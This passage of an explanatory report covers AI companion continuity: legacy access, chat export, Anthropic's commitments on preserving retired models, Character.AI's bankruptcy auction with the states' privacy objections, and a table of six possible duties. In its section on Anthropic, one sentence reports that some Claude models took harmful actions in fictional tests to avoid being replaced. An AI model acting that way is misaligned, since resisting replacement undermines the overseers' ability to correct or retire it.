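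Legacy access has been just as unpredictable. Character.AI offered it for only some models, and for about ten days after launching PipSqueak 2. Luka restored the old Replika companions in response to a crisis, not under a standing policy.

Export is more common. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Character.AI users can export their data or delete their accounts (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). With a transcript, someone can reread old chats or give a new model examples of the companion's manner. The transcript doesn't include the provider's instructions or show which memories the software selected for each reply.

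Providers are inconsistent about disclosing which model is in use. ChatGPT's menu names models, but safety routing can send a message to a model other than the one selected. Character.AI stopped developing its own models after its founders left, and by 2025 it relied on open models from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Users can infer from a product name like PipSqueak 2 that something has changed, but not whose model the product uses.

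### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them.

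Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value the character of a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. Models might also have interests that matter morally. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, so retiring models more carefully might make them safer.

The interviews are for the models' sake and for safety, and do not directly benefit users. Preserving the weights could benefit both models and users if Anthropic later makes the model available again. The commitments do not guarantee continued access or set a minimum notice period for people who use Claude as a companion.

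Anthropic's clearest measure for users was a support page with advice on moving between models. It published the page after a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers included a request for more support for people attached to particular models. Anthropic also said it was exploring ways to keep some models available after retirement. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, giving them the kind of legacy access that GPT-4o users had campaigned for.

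### Character.AI changes hands

A promise to store a model for the lifetime of the company ends if the company closes. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it told users that the service was still running but would be wound down if the company couldn't find a suitable buyer. Users were warned, but they didn't know whether or when their characters would disappear.

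In bankruptcy, a company can sell its characters, models and chat histories to pay its creditors. One company asked to sell these assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This generally means that the buyer gets the assets without the seller's debts, so a user with a complaint against the seller may be unable to pursue it against the buyer.

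The first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder was incorporated only one day before Character.AI selected it. Its backer was initially confidential, but Giella reports that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that, under the initial contract, promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed.

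On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. Character.AI had told users in its policy that it didn't sell personal information for money.

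At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review how a sale would affect users. The attorneys general later asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale and to impose conditions protecting users. They also argued that the platform couldn't be transferred without the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require. So these laws may constrain a sale, even though they don't give users a say in it.

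Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says users' information will transfer with the platform so they can still access their accounts, characters and chats. Under-18s' accounts and their data will not transfer. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

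The sale of Character.AI could change little at first for an adult with a companion there. The buyer is acquiring the AI models as well as the brand and apps, so the character could keep its manner and history. But the buyer will also be able to change the character, and Character.AI has announced no commitment to keep any model for a particular period. It says the buyer will maintain its safety and privacy standards, which is a weaker assurance than a binding condition of the kind the states asked for.

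Users who distrust the buyer can delete their accounts before the sale closes, which protects their privacy but ends their access to the companion. Exporting their data first would save the conversations, but not the model that produced the companion's replies. European users may have more protection after the sale, since a bankruptcy sale may not override the GDPR, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

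Excluding minors' accounts meets the states' most urgent demand, but teenagers who lost open-ended chat in 2025 will presumably also lose the old conversations they could still reread, unless they export them in time. Some chats written by minors may still be transferred, such as those of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult or those a 19-year-old wrote at 16. The attorneys general had asked for protection based on a user's age when the chat took place, which would cover the 19-year-old.

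Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors may not survive the sale either. In October the states warned that a buyer could reverse the ban because the company had adopted it voluntarily, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Six possible duties

Supporters of all three views could accept notice, honest labelling and export, as long as a company may act first in an emergency. They disagree most about whether users should have a lasting choice of model. Campaigners have taken that dispute beyond the companies, and *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation* reports that the #keep4o movement appears in the written submissions to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

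Lange's proposals go furthest on review because he wants independent scrutiny of updates that affect established relationships. The case for practical support is plausible, but there is still limited evidence that it reduces distress. In the table, "continuity" is the view that users are owed continuity and a say, "freedom" is the view that providers must be free to change a model, and "control" is Lange's view.

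| Duty | Which views support it | Who already does it | Does any law demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change or ending | All three, with an exception for urgent harm | OpenAI and Character.AI, for varying periods; Doubao gave three months | In the EU, for changes that do more than minor harm to a consumer's use; not under California's or New York's companion laws |
| Honest labelling of the model and its changes | Continuity and control; compatible with freedom | OpenAI in part, through its menu and release notes | EU consumer law requires clear information about many changes, but not the model's name; California and New York require only disclosure that it is an AI |
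| Choice of model | Continuity; control supports an opt-out period; freedom opposes an open-ended right | Anthropic for Claude Opus 3; OpenAI and Character.AI temporarily | No, but free access to the old version can replace the EU right to cancel |
| Export of chats and memories | Continuity and control; compatible with freedom | OpenAI and Character.AI for chats; memories are less consistently covered | The GDPR does for personal data the user provided, but not for the model |
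| Support through the change | All three, to different degrees | Anthropic through a guidance page; Doubao through transfers to a sister app | Not for changes; California and New York require crisis referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| Review before release | Control wants independent review of effects on relationships; freedom supports safety testing | OpenAI tests for safety, but not independently for effects on relationships | China requires safety assessments before launch and at certain user numbers |
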